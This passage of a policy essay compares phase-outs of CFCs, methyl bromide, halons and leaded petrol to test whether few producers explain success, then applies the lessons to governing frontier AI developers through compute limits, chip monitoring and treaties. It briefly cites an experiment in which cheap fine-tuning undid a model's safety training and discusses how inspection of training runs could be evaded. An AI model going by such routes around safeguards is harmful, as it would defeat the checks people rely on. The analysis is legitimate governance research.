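European aerosol companies at first expected the chemical industry to supply a "drop-in" substitute, one that would work in existing equipment with little change. Producers offered HCFC-22. Then Johnson Wax and Talbec started advertising spray cans with no ozone-depleting propellant, and other companies felt they could no longer defend HCFCs. Within about two years of the treaty, the European industry was moving to hydrocarbons such as propane and butane. Converting a factory to hydrocarbons cost more at the start, but the propellant was cheaper than HCFC-22.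 The CFC producers lost the European aerosol market much as they had lost the American one in the 1970s.

Electronics companies looked less likely to move quickly. They cleaned circuit boards with CFC-113, which chemical companies said would be harder to replace than CFC-11 or CFC-12. The US military, the world's largest buyer of electronics, also required its suppliers to use CFC solvents. But in 1988 AT&T and Petroferm announced that a naturally derived product could clean the boards instead. Other companies changed their manufacturing so that the boards needed no cleaning. World consumption of CFC-113 fell 54 per cent, from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. UNEP (1993) reported that one company had even built F-16 fighter aircraft with almost no CFCs or methyl chloroform, another ozone-depleting solvent.

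Falkner gives three reasons for this speed. The solvent was a tiny part of the product's cost and did not end up in the product. Electronics companies did not think their success depended on their chemical suppliers. They were also used to changing how they made things.

Makers of refrigerators and air conditioners had much closer ties to the CFC producers and waited for them to find a solution. The producers first offered HCFC-22 and later HFC-134a. The use of ozone-depleting substances in refrigeration rose from about 420,000 tonnes in 1985 to over 480,000 in 1990, and began to fall only after that.

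| User industry | Ties to CFC producers | Main replacement | Change in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| European aerosols | Weak | Hydrocarbons | Mostly on course for a 90% cut by the end of 1990 |
| Electronics (CFC-113) | Weak | Other cleaners, or no cleaning | −54%, 1988–92 |
| Refrigeration and air conditioning | Close | HCFCs and HFCs | About +14%, 1985–90 |

The periods differ, but the fastest progress seems to have come where the producers had the least influence. That does not prove their influence caused the delay. Aerosol companies already had a cheap alternative. Cooling equipment lasts for years and needs refills, so demand for CFCs continued after companies redesigned their products. In 1993 there were about 140 million American cars with air conditioners that might need more CFCs, whereas a circuit board needs no more solvent once it leaves the factory. Electronics is the most informative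 of the three industries because experts had expected it to be one of the slowest.

Household refrigerators allow a closer comparison, because manufacturers in different countries chose different replacements for the same product. In June 1992 Greenpeace arranged for DKK Scharfenstein, a nearly bankrupt East German manufacturer, to build ten hydrocarbon refrigerators. The main German manufacturers campaigned against the idea and then adopted it. By 1996 hydrocarbon models had 90 per cent of the German household market, which badly hurt Hoechst's plans to sell HFC-134a. American manufacturers stayed with HFC-134a, partly because safety rules effectively kept hydrocarbon refrigerators out. Yet by about 1996 manufacturers in both countries were selling refrigerators without CFCs. The producers' influence affected who sold the replacement more than it affected when CFCs disappeared from new refrigerators.

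### Whether a limit on supply explains all three

Defenders of the few-producers view can reply that all these industries bought from the same small group of companies. Governments limited what those companies could sell, and the users had to adjust.

A single limit on CFC supply can make industries switch to substitutes at very different speeds, even without any influence from producers. In an invented example, aerosol companies use 40 tonnes of CFCs and can switch for $1 a kilogram, electronics companies use 20 and can switch for $3, and refrigeration companies use 40 and can switch for $10. A government then cuts the total supply from 100 tonnes to 50. The price of CFCs rises by $3 a kilogram, which is enough to make all the aerosol companies and half of the electronics companies switch. Refrigeration companies pay the extra $3 and keep using CFCs. They start to switch only if the government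 cuts supply below 40 tonnes.

Real users moved away from CFCs before the treaty's limits could have forced them to. In 1991 the treaty's technical panel expected world consumption of CFCs to fall to half its 1986 level by 1992, when the treaty still required only a freeze. The reply therefore depends on expected shortages and on national measures such as the American tax on CFCs. DeSombre notes that some people credit such taxes more than the regulations, though governments would probably not have introduced the taxes without the treaty.

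The small number of producers mattered most to the users who were slowest to replace CFCs. DuPont planned to close its CFC plants in developed countries by January 1995, a year before the legal deadline. American car makers did not plan to start using HFC-134a until 1994, and millions of their customers faced higher repair costs. After the car makers lobbied for more CFCs, the US government asked DuPont to keep producing them for another year, which was embarrassing because the government had been pressing for a faster phase-out. If there had been many producers, the car makers could have bought CFCs from another one.

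The aerosol and electronics industries show that industries with many companies can change quickly. They are weaker evidence about whether few producers were necessary, because both industries changed while governments were limiting the supply of CFCs, which a few companies produced.

### Methyl bromide

Methyl bromide is a poisonous gas that farmers use to kill soil pests before planting. Its production was more concentrated than CFC production. In the 1990s, three companies made about 75 per cent of the world's supply: Great Lakes Chemical and Albemarle in the United States, and Dead Sea Bromine in Israel. These figures come from *Great Lakes Chemical Corporation*, a profile by the campaign group CorpWatch, but industry analysts gave the same share. There were at least nine producers in all, including Atochem, the main one in Western Europe, and five Japanese companies that together made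 about a tenth of the total.

Methyl bromide took much longer to phase out than CFCs, though it should have been at least as easy if concentration were enough. Governments added it to the treaty in 1992 but agreed only to freeze production and consumption from 1995. In 1997 they agreed that developed countries would cut its use by 25 per cent in 1999, 50 per cent in 2001 and 70 per cent in 2003, and end it in 2005. Developing countries had until 2015. Treatments that kill pests in traded goods were exempt.

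Exemptions from the 2005 methyl bromide deadline were easier to get than exemptions from the CFC phase-out. For CFCs, a country could get an exemption only if a use was critical for health, safety or the functioning of society. For methyl bromide, a government only had to find that going without it would cause a "significant market disruption" and that users had no affordable alternative. The United States received exemptions for nearly 10,000 tonnes in 2005, about 40 per cent of what it had used in 1991, and for over 5,000 tonnes in 2007.

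Most of the pressure for these exemptions came from farmers. About half of the methyl bromide used in the United States went to tomatoes in Florida and strawberries in California. The treaty's expert committee reported in 1998 that alternatives existed for 95 per cent of uses, but growers said these were too expensive or did not work well enough on their land. Studies funded by the California Strawberry Commission predicted that growers would lose sales to competitors elsewhere. Other economists estimated that the growers' eventual costs would be a fraction of those in the American application. In 2003 the American delegation warned that refusing its request could destroy domestic support for the treaty.

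Strawberry growers lobbied effectively even though there are many more farmers than chemical companies, so users do not have to be few to organize well. Small-group theory would not have predicted this, but California grew about 90 per cent of American strawberries, so the growers shared a region, a crop and an organization that could pay for research.

Methyl bromide producers had little reason to help with the phase-out. CFC companies could sell HCFCs and HFCs, but Jonathan Banks, a co-chair of the expert committee, pointed out in 1998 that the methyl bromide industry made no alternatives and so had no business interest in them. Producers had seats on the committee. They and many users fought for its 1994 report to conclude that no alternatives existed, and they attacked the report when it came out. Great Lakes also belonged to three industry groups set up around methyl bromide.

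Jehn's 2026 blog post on the lessons of the Montreal Protocol partly credits the treaty's success to the fact that "a few countries and a few companies" made the chemicals. That explanation is incomplete, because methyl bromide also came from a few countries and companies, yet its phase-out was delayed. The post blames the delay on lobbying, especially by American farmers, and says that the predicted market disruption never came.

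The European Union gave up methyl bromide much faster than the United States. In 2007 its exemptions totaled about 700 tonnes, less than a seventh of the American amount. Both had access to the same suppliers, so the number of producers cannot explain the difference. Farmers' political influence and their fear of foreign competition are more likely reasons.

The phase-out of methyl bromide was more a slow success than a failure. American exemptions roughly halved between 2005 and 2007, and the UNEP Ozone Secretariat recorded that developed countries were submitting fewer requests in the 2012 round. But they were still requesting exemptions twenty years after methyl bromide was added to the treaty's list, whereas they had ended general production of CFCs within nine years of the 1987 agreement.

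### Halons

Halons put out fires without leaving a residue, which made them useful in computer rooms and aircraft. As with CFCs, only a few companies made them, at least in the United States, but a quick phase-out at first seemed unlikely. According to the National Academies, the 1985 Vienna Convention mentioned halons only briefly, in an annex, because analysts thought that they rarely escaped and that demand would fall as computers got smaller. Few substitutes were known in 1986. The Montreal Protocol's first expert committee on halons could not agree on a full phase-out and proposed a 60 per cent cut.

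Developed countries stopped making halons on 1 January 1994, two years before they stopped making CFCs. UNEP's *Annex A* gives later dates for developing countries, which had to freeze halon production and consumption in 2002, halve them by 2005 and end them by 2010. Both groups could apply for exemptions for essential uses.

Halons were easier to stop making because people mostly store them. A fire extinguisher may sit unused for decades, and only a small part of the halon that users bought was ever used to put out fires. Users could avoid unnecessary releases and recover the gas from old equipment. If users held 100,000 tonnes and lost 3,000 a year to fires and leaks (both figures are invented), the stock would last more than 33 years without new production. A strawberry grower who fumigates with methyl bromide has no such reserve, because the gas escapes from the soil and the next crop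 needs more.

The ban depended on managing this stock well. According to the National Academies, users had to be free to trade existing halons and use recycled ones, and governments needed a way to allow new production if supplies ran short. EPA's *Halons Program* says that recycled halons have been the only supply in the United States since 1994. DeSombre cites evidence that oil and gas experts who served on the treaty's panels later changed how their companies fought fires.

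Halons remained in use after production ended. *The importance of continuing to carefully manage the world’s existing halon resources*, an article from a halon industry group, cites a treaty report's estimate that commercial aviation will need halons for another 40 to 50 years.

Halons fit poorly with both the profit explanation and the few-producers view. Companies stopped making them long before replacement chemicals were fully on the market, so sales of substitutes cannot be the main reason for the early ban. Having few producers probably made the ban easier to enforce, but the large existing stock of halons better explains why governments could impose it so early.

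### Lead additives in petrol

For most of the twentieth century, refiners added lead compounds to petrol to stop it igniting too early in the engine. Only four companies ever made these compounds in the United States. In 1974, DuPont had 38.4 per cent of the market, Ethyl 33.5, PPG 16.2 and Nalco 11.8, according to the Second Circuit appeals court's ruling in *E.I. du Pont De Nemours & Co. v. F.T.C* (1984). These shares give a Herfindahl index of 0.30, close to the 0.35 for American CFC production in 1986. DuPont was the largest company in both markets.

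The American phase-out of lead is unusual because EPA regulated refiners instead of directly regulating the four producers of the additive, although the Clean Air Act allowed it to control the manufacture of fuel additives. In 1973 it required each refiner to cut the average lead content of all its petrol to 0.5 grams a gallon over five years. All four producers and the refiners' trade association sued. A panel of the D.C. Circuit overturned the limits in December 1974, but the full court restored them by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976).

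The ten largest of the 154 refiners bought only about 30 per cent of the lead additives, yet American use fell from more than a billion pounds in 1974 to about 400 million in 1980. Regulators therefore did not need to work through a handful of companies to make rapid progress. Catalytic converters also contributed to the fall. Almost all new cars had them from 1975, and lead ruins them, so drivers of these cars had to buy unleaded petrol whatever the refiners preferred.

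Lead additives sold outside the United States show that having few producers does little to end production when nobody makes them stop. In 1993 Associated Octel, a British company, had about 60 per cent of world sales and Ethyl about 30 per cent, according to the US Federal Trade Commission's complaint *In the Matter of The Associated Octel Company Ltd* (1998). In 1994 Ethyl closed its only factory, in Canada, under an agreement that let it buy up to 35,000 tonnes of additives a year from Octel at a discount and resell them. The commission alleged that this arrangement tended to raise prices. The two companies cooperated easily, but they did so to keep a shrinking business profitable.

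Pearce (*Heavy Responsibility*, 1996) reported that one Octel factory in north-west England made 80 per cent of the world's tetraethyl lead, the main lead additive. By 1999 only three companies in the world made lead additives, and Octel was buying one of the other two, according to the FTC. By 2010 Octel, by then called Innospec, was the only remaining maker of tetraethyl lead, according to AINonline's *Former tetraethyl lead exec settles bribery case* (2010).

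The phase-out of leaded petrol still took decades. Fuels & Lubes' *UNEP partnership announces end of lead use in gasoline* gives the end dates as 1983 for Japan, 1996 for the United States and 2000 for the European Union. But 117 countries still used leaded petrol in 2002, according to UNEP's *The Fuels Campaign*, and the last of them, Algeria, stopped only in July 2021. In the mid-1990s Britain could have cut off most of the world's supply by closing a single factory, but Octel kept exporting even after the European Union had stopped using leaded petrol.

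Innospec also worked to keep its remaining customers. SEC (2010), a statement by the American financial regulator, alleges that the company paid about $6.3 million in bribes and promised another $2.9 million to sell its additive in Iraq and Indonesia. Some of the money went to Indonesian officials while the country was planning to switch to unleaded petrol, and some paid to make sure a rival additive failed a test in Iraq. Innospec settled the American case without admitting the allegations. In Britain it pleaded guilty to bribing Indonesian officials, according to the Serious Fraud Office's *Two More Guilty in Innospec Conspiracy Trial*. Peeples (2014) quotes a company note saying that Indonesia had planned to be lead-free in 2000 and had since bought 28,390 tons of the additive for $277 million. The company therefore had a strong reason to want Indonesia to delay, though nobody can say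 how much of the delay the bribes caused.

Lead additives also show that concentration can result from a phase-out. As demand fell, producers left and nobody replaced them. Federal Register (1999) lists obstacles for a new producer, including the cost of a factory, environmental rules, falling demand and the eventual cost of site cleanup. By the time the industry had a single producer, most rich countries had already stopped using leaded petrol. Counting producers late in a phase-out can therefore make concentration look like a cause of success when it is partly an effect.

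### Comparing the four chemicals

| Chemical | Number of producers | Did producers gain from substitutes? | User opposition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | About 18 outside the Soviet bloc and India in 1981; six made about half | Yes, the largest expected to | Weak in aerosols, stronger in refrigeration and cars | Developed countries 1996, developing countries 2010 |
| Methyl bromide | At least nine; three made about 75% | No | Strong, from farmers | Developed countries 2005, with large exemptions; developing countries 2015 |
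| Halons | Three with US allowances | Little before production ended | Limited, because users could recycle | Developed countries 1994, developing countries 2010 |
| Lead additives | Four in the US in 1974; one of tetraethyl lead worldwide by 2010 | Little | US refiners sued; weak opposition later | Japan 1983, US 1996, last country 2021 |

The comparison is fairly strong evidence that having few producers is not enough for a quick phase-out. Concentrated industries made both methyl bromide and lead additives, yet each outlasted CFCs in either rich or poor countries.

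These four chemicals provide much less evidence about whether few producers were necessary, because none of them had a large number of producers. A proper test would need a chemical that governments eliminated even though hundreds of independent companies made it. China's many small CFC plants come closest. The government closed them, but it had money from the Multilateral Fund, and illegal production followed. The 154 American refiners are better evidence that governments can regulate a large group, though the refiners bought lead additives rather than making them.

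Among the three ozone-depleting chemicals, user opposition fits the outcomes better than the number of producers or their profits. Halon users could draw on existing stocks and switched first, while strawberry and tomato growers fought hardest and switched last. But someone who already knows that a phase-out was slow can easily call the opposition to it "strong". A better test would be to measure how much each group of users expected, before the rules took effect, to pay for switching, and then check whether those costs predicted the delay.

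Four cases are also too few to separate the possible causes. The three conditions in the table have eight possible combinations even if each can only be present or absent, and four chemicals can cover at most half of them. The cases are not independent either. Great Lakes, a leading methyl bromide producer, owned Octel in the 1990s, and Albemarle began as part of Ethyl. DuPont made both CFCs and lead additives. Some of the similarities may therefore come from the habits of a few companies rather than from how concentrated their industries were.

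Several differences that the table leaves out could also explain the results. Lead mostly harms people near the roads where cars burn it, so a country that bans it gets most of the benefit and has reason to act without a treaty. But the lack of a treaty also meant that no trade restrictions pushed slower countries to follow, and more than a hundred governments each had to decide for themselves. Methyl bromide came under control after some American politicians had begun to attack ozone science, and its looser exemption rule gave users something to lobby for that CFC users never had. DuPont also had less to lose than Octel, because CFCs were a minor part of its business, whereas lead additives were a major source of income for Octel, which had no comparable replacement to sell.

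## What the ozone record implies for frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers are the few companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Some people who want international limits on AI cite the Montreal Protocol as a precedent.

### Who draws the comparison

The longest discussion is the Center for Humane Technology's *The Crisis That United Humanity* (2025), an episode of the podcast Your Undivided Attention. The hosts present the ozone treaty as a blueprint for AI, because in both cases governments have to restrain companies that are racing one another. Their guest Susan Solomon, a scientist who investigated the ozone hole in Antarctica in the 1980s, was more cautious. She said that perhaps a dozen powerful companies made CFCs, but "there just wasn't a big positive for them in staying in the game". In her view, AI companies are thinking about the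 enormous amounts of money they could make.

The Center's summary also overstates how many parties joined the treaty at the start. It describes all 198 members coming together in Montreal two years after the discovery of the ozone hole, but only 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed in 1987. The rest joined later. If the Protocol is a blueprint, it supports starting with a small group.

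In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) cites the CFC ban alongside treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to show that governments have restricted dangerous technologies before, not that doing so again would be easy. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a treaty to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at all mental tasks.

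One commenter on a 2024 forum post by Dlal that celebrated the Protocol called ozone "an exceptionally easy problem to solve", because the industry had few plants and could easily switch to other chemicals. Another answered that AI is also heavily concentrated, so governments could pause it for a while if they wanted to.

### How concentrated frontier AI is

By the usual rankings, three American companies make the strongest public models. In November 2026, the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Google's new model third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*). The Future of Life Institute's 2025 safety index covered a broader group of seven companies, five American and two Chinese (Zhipu AI and DeepSeek). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reproduces the index's grades.

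AI has no equivalent of tonnes produced, so no developer's share can be calculated the way DuPont's can. The closest substitute is computing power. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites 2025 data from the research group Epoch AI, which put about three quarters of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters in the United States and about 15 per cent in China. Those two shares alone give a Herfindahl index of 0.59, equivalent to 1.7 countries with equal shares. The index for CFC production in 1986, counting the European Community as one country, was about 0.27, equivalent to 3.7 countries with equal shares.

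The supply of chips is even more concentrated. Nvidia, an American company, designs many of the chips used for AI. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures many of their key components, and ASML in the Netherlands makes machines that the chip factories need. Scher estimates that about three factories make all the processors for these chips, though he calls the figure speculative.

| | CFCs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
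| Leading companies | Six made about half of world output in 1986 | Three made the top-ranked public models in November 2026 |
| Two largest countries or blocs | About 69% of output in 1986 | About 90% of computing power in 2025 |
| Concentration index by country | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| Factories | At least 33 CFC plants in 1981 | About three for the key chips |

AI is therefore at least as concentrated as CFC production was. But the CFC companies owned the plants that made the controlled product, whereas AI developers depend on chips that other companies make. A government could regulate the developers, the chip makers or both, and one group might accept a rule that the other strongly opposed.

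### Talks about a common limit

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. They argue in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that a developer should have to show that its safeguards are adequate before passing each limit.

Such limits need a unit of measurement. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. If *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then:

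loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

perplexity = e^loss

Better models have lower perplexity. If a model gives the three correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, which means its average uncertainty is the same as for a choice among four equally likely tokens.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied within days, publishing the company's own figures and offering to work on shared measures. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) objects that loss covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for good results in tasks such as writing code. Kaplan argues that a limit on loss would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game, and push companies towards more reinforcement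 learning.

The European Community had a similar problem when it capped only two CFCs and output of others grew. The Montreal negotiators avoided it by limiting a weighted total, using weights that chemists could measure. Nobody knows how to weight a unit of pretraining against a unit of reinforcement learning, so AI negotiators would first have to answer a scientific question that was mostly settled for CFCs.

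Having few developers probably helped these talks to start. Two companies could exchange sensitive figures within weeks, and three leading developers form only three pairs. But Pachocki admitted that the published figures give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

But as Kaplan describes the plan, each company would adopt the limits individually and promise not to cross them until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. This was not yet a negotiation like the one in Montreal. Fauchet (2026) objects in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises* that a company with stricter standards than its rivals falls behind them. The CFC record supports this objection. DuPont backed a limit only if it also bound its European competitors, and governments enforced the limit.

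The first attempt at restraint by a single AI company also looks small. On the day of OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

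In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on OpenAI's post, Downes (2026) dismisses the company's evolving limits as "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That may be too harsh, since the ozone treaty also began with a weak limit that its members could revise. But the Montreal limits became stricter, whereas OpenAI's could loosen as safety techniques improve, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*. If a limit will loosen, a company that dislikes it can wait, and has an interest in declaring the safety techniques good enough.

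### Whether a developer could profit from a limit

DuPont could expect a ban on CFCs to create a market for its substitutes. OpenAI and Anthropic have no obvious equivalent, because a limit would delay the more capable models they hope to sell next. They also have more at stake, since AI is nearly their whole business and CFCs were a small part of DuPont's. Google is more like DuPont or Hoechst in that respect, because it has large businesses besides AI models.

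Scher compares a CFC market of about $10 billion with Nvidia's stock market value of $4 trillion, and guesses that the AI industry is about thirty times larger. The comparison is loose because a company's market value reflects the profits investors expect over many years, while the CFC figure measures yearly sales. The Los Angeles Times also valued the CFC market at only $2.7 billion a year. The true ratio is uncertain, but AI companies would clearly be giving up far more than CFC producers did.

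A limit could still save developers money by ending an expensive race. In a hypothetical example, two developers each have revenue of 100 and spend 60 training a new model. If only one stops, it loses 80 of its revenue to the other.

| Profit of each developer | B trains | B stops |
|---|---|---|
| A trains | A 40, B 40 | A 120, B 20 |
| A stops | A 20, B 120 | A 100, B 100 |

Each of the two AI developers does better by training, whatever the other does, but each would earn 100 instead of 40 if something forced them both to stop. CFC producers could gain similarly from a cap on output.

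If the leading AI companies stopped at a limit, any gain would last only until competitors reached the same level and could compete with them on price. Large CFC producers had more protection because the cost of making substitutes kept small producers out. The leading AI companies would therefore profit from a limit mainly if it also held back everyone behind them.

A rule requiring proof of safeguards might favour companies that have already invested in safety research, much as the CFC ban favoured companies that could make HFCs. This is speculation, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has given it as a reason for its proposals.

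DuPont's motive in 1986 was fear of stricter American rules, which fits the AI companies better. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the US Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. A company that has been through this might prefer a limit it helped write to one imposed on it, even if it would rather have no limit.

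#### What governments stand to gain

No government thought that making CFCs would give it military power. AI is different, and Altman and Brockman write that countries have a growing stake in having the most capable systems. Manheim argues in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (2026) that agreements look unstable because a country that broke one and built a superintelligence it could control would gain a "tremendous" advantage.

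Scher's answer is that an uncontrolled superintelligence would destroy the country that built it along with everyone else, so breaking the agreement brings no advantage. The two positions differ mainly over the chance of losing control. Call that chance *q*, the gain from a controlled system *G*, and the loss from an uncontrolled one *L*. A government that cares only about its own expected gain will build if:

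(1 − *q*)*G* > *qL*, or *q* < *G*/(*G* + *L*)

If a government thinks the loss from losing control of an AI system would be nine times the gain from keeping control, it will hold back only if it puts the chance of losing control, *q*, above 10 per cent. If one government puts *q* at 5 per cent and another at 30 per cent, only the second will want to hold back, and having just two governments does not help much with that disagreement. Measurements narrowed a similar disagreement over ozone, but there may be no measurement of *q* before somebody builds the system.

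In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2026) compares AI with successful cases of arms control on eight dimensions and judges AI less favourable for coordination on most of them. He also notes, in line with small-group theory, that the temptation to defect can grow with the number of actors. This is a good argument for acting while there are few developers, but it doesn't show whether the temptation is already too strong.

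### Lobbying over AI laws

AI companies are few enough to organize against regulation, as the CFC producers did in the 1970s. At least one is trying to shape a law rather than prevent one. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in the US Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* reports that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and the people who evaluated models would need no licence. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, in wording that Anthropic called "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite.

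DuPont behaved similarly from 1986. Its support still mattered because the parties to the treaty later made it much stricter than the company had first wanted. The same could happen with AI if Congress could tighten a weak law as easily as the parties tightened the treaty.

The states have gone ahead in the meantime. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes three laws:

- California's, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days.
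- New York's, which takes effect in January 2027, applies to frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year and requires reports within 72 hours.
- Illinois has a similar law that also takes effect in 2027.

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. These laws require disclosure and inspection but do not cap what a model can do. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.2 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company covered. The industry has not prevented legislation, but so far the laws require about as little of it as the European Community's first CFC rules required of chemical companies.

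Opposition from users slowed the phase-out of methyl bromide, but users may object less to a limit on future AI models. Such a limit would leave existing models in place, whereas a CFC ban took away something that refrigerator makers were already using. Businesses that have planned around better models would still object, and so might patients hoping for new treatments.

Chatham House (2026), a British policy institute, thinks that the political economy of AI makes international coordination "close to impossible" for now, and it advises governments to prepare for a crisis that changes this. As an example, it notes that an amendment to the ozone treaty to cut HFCs was fully drafted years before governments adopted one at Kigali in 2016. This account attributes the treaty's progress to timing and preparation rather than to the number of producers, and it fits the shift in governments' positions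 between 1985 and 1987.

Waiting for a crisis is dangerous if the crisis might be the catastrophe itself. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) advises acting now instead of waiting for another warning shot. Governments had time to respond to the ozone hole because the damage grew over years and was mostly over a continent with few inhabitants.

### What inspectors could count

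Ozone officials counted the tonnes of CFCs that left a factory. An AI model is a computer file, so it can't be measured in tonnes, and its developer can use it internally without selling it. Most proposals for regulating AI measure computing power instead.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a limit on the number of calculations in a training run, a registry of chips, caps on chip production and checks on buyers. The European Union already presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A cluster capable of 10²⁰ calculations a second, another figure in regulatory proposals, would reach that total in about 28 hours at full speed.

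Large clusters of AI chips are hard to hide. Scher says one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, draws about as much power as an average home, so 50,000 need as much as a sizeable town. Inspectors could also record every chip that leaves the few factories that make them. Small clusters are much harder to find, and Scher's draft treaty would cover any group of chips equivalent to eight H100s, which cost $200,000 to $300,000 and would fit in an ordinary room.

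A chip is more like a chemical reactor than a tonne of CFC, because it lasts for years and what it produces depends on how its owner uses it. Counting chips therefore gives an upper limit on what a country could train, just as counting CFC plants gave an upper limit on production. That limit can be very loose, as the European capacity cap of 1980 was.

To find out what the chips are doing, inspectors would need other methods, which Scher describes as early-stage research:

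- The chips could report their own workloads, but a government that owns them might tamper with them.
- Inspectors could restrict the connections between groups of chips. Large training runs need constant communication between groups, while running a finished model does not. Better methods of training across separate sites would weaken this check.
- Owners could hand over records of their calculations, and inspectors could repeat a small sample elsewhere to see whether the results matched.

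Even an accurate count of calculations would become less useful over time, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. If the computing required fell threefold each year, an invented rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ calculations to train today would take a ninth as many in two years. The Protocol did not face this problem, because a kilogram of CFC-11 destroys as much ozone now as it did in 1987. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel lower the threshold whenever tests show that models are achieving the same results with less computing.

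Regulators could instead monitor work inside the companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes to track how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators check such figures.

Secrecy has already limited what an outside evaluator of a frontier AI developer could publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on extensive access to the company, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. British ministers withheld CFC production figures for a similar reason. In both cases the inspectors saw more than the public did. But Britain's producers were hiding only their market shares, whereas AI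 developers are protecting methods that would help a rival build the dangerous product.

AI also has no equivalent of the station on Jeju that detected illegal CFC-11 in the air, because a secret training run leaves no trace in the atmosphere. Power use, whistleblowers or intelligence agencies might reveal such a run, but someone would have to know where to look.

#### Chip smuggling

Smugglers are already trying to get around the controls on chips. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang told a US Senate hearing that he now believes people are smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, according to PBS News's *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*. Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* reports that Huang said Nvidia had complied with export controls, and that a Justice Department official knew of no evidence of wrongdoing by him or the company.

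Gomes reports that American authorities broke up a network that had used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about eight months. At Scher's prices, that is roughly 4,000 to 6,000 chips, or about a tenth of a 50,000-chip data centre. This was only one network, so the total number smuggled could be much higher.

Legal sellers of CFCs reported smugglers because the smugglers were taking their business. Nvidia has already sold the chips that get smuggled, so it has less to gain commercially from catching smugglers than the CFC sellers had. Smuggled chips also keep working for years, whereas a cylinder of CFC-12 was used up after refilling a few car air conditioners.

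### How quickly others can catch up

Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a result that costs $1,000 today would cost about $77 in a year and $6 in two. On one PhD-level science test, the cost fell much faster, by a factor of 750 in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents.

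These figures describe the cost of using models and do not mean that a newcomer can train a leading model for a thirteenth of last year's price. Gomes points out that the largest savings have come in running models that someone else has trained, and that the computing needed for advanced training is still becoming more concentrated.

Newcomers often do not need to train a model. Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and change. The best of these are Chinese and only months behind the leading American models. According to Gomes, the website Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and people can run smaller ones on ordinary computers.

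Copying a model takes only a download and enough storage, without the plant and steady supply of raw materials that a new CFC producer needed. Inspectors could confirm that a CFC factory had been dismantled, but nobody can prove that every copy of a file is gone. Safeguards inside the model offer little protection, as Gomes cites an experiment in which ten examples and less than $0.20 of further training were enough to undermine a model's safety training.

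Having few developers can support a limit on training more capable models, which still takes enormous clusters, but not a ban on capabilities already in released models. Any agreement that relies on this concentration would have to take effect before a dangerous capability spreads. The Montreal Protocol worked even though CFCs were already in hundreds of millions of refrigerators when it began.

Trade restrictions might slow the spread of frontier AI, as they did with CFCs. Most countries cannot make advanced chips, so members of an AI treaty could refuse to supply countries that stayed out. Gomes notes that only 30 countries have public cloud data centres with AI chips. But the ozone treaty's trade rules had much less force against China and India, which could make their own CFCs. The threat of losing chip supplies might likewise be weakest against China, the country whose membership would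 matter most, because the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong open-weight model in January 2025 despite American limits on chip exports.

### A limited period for agreement, or a lasting advantage for the leaders

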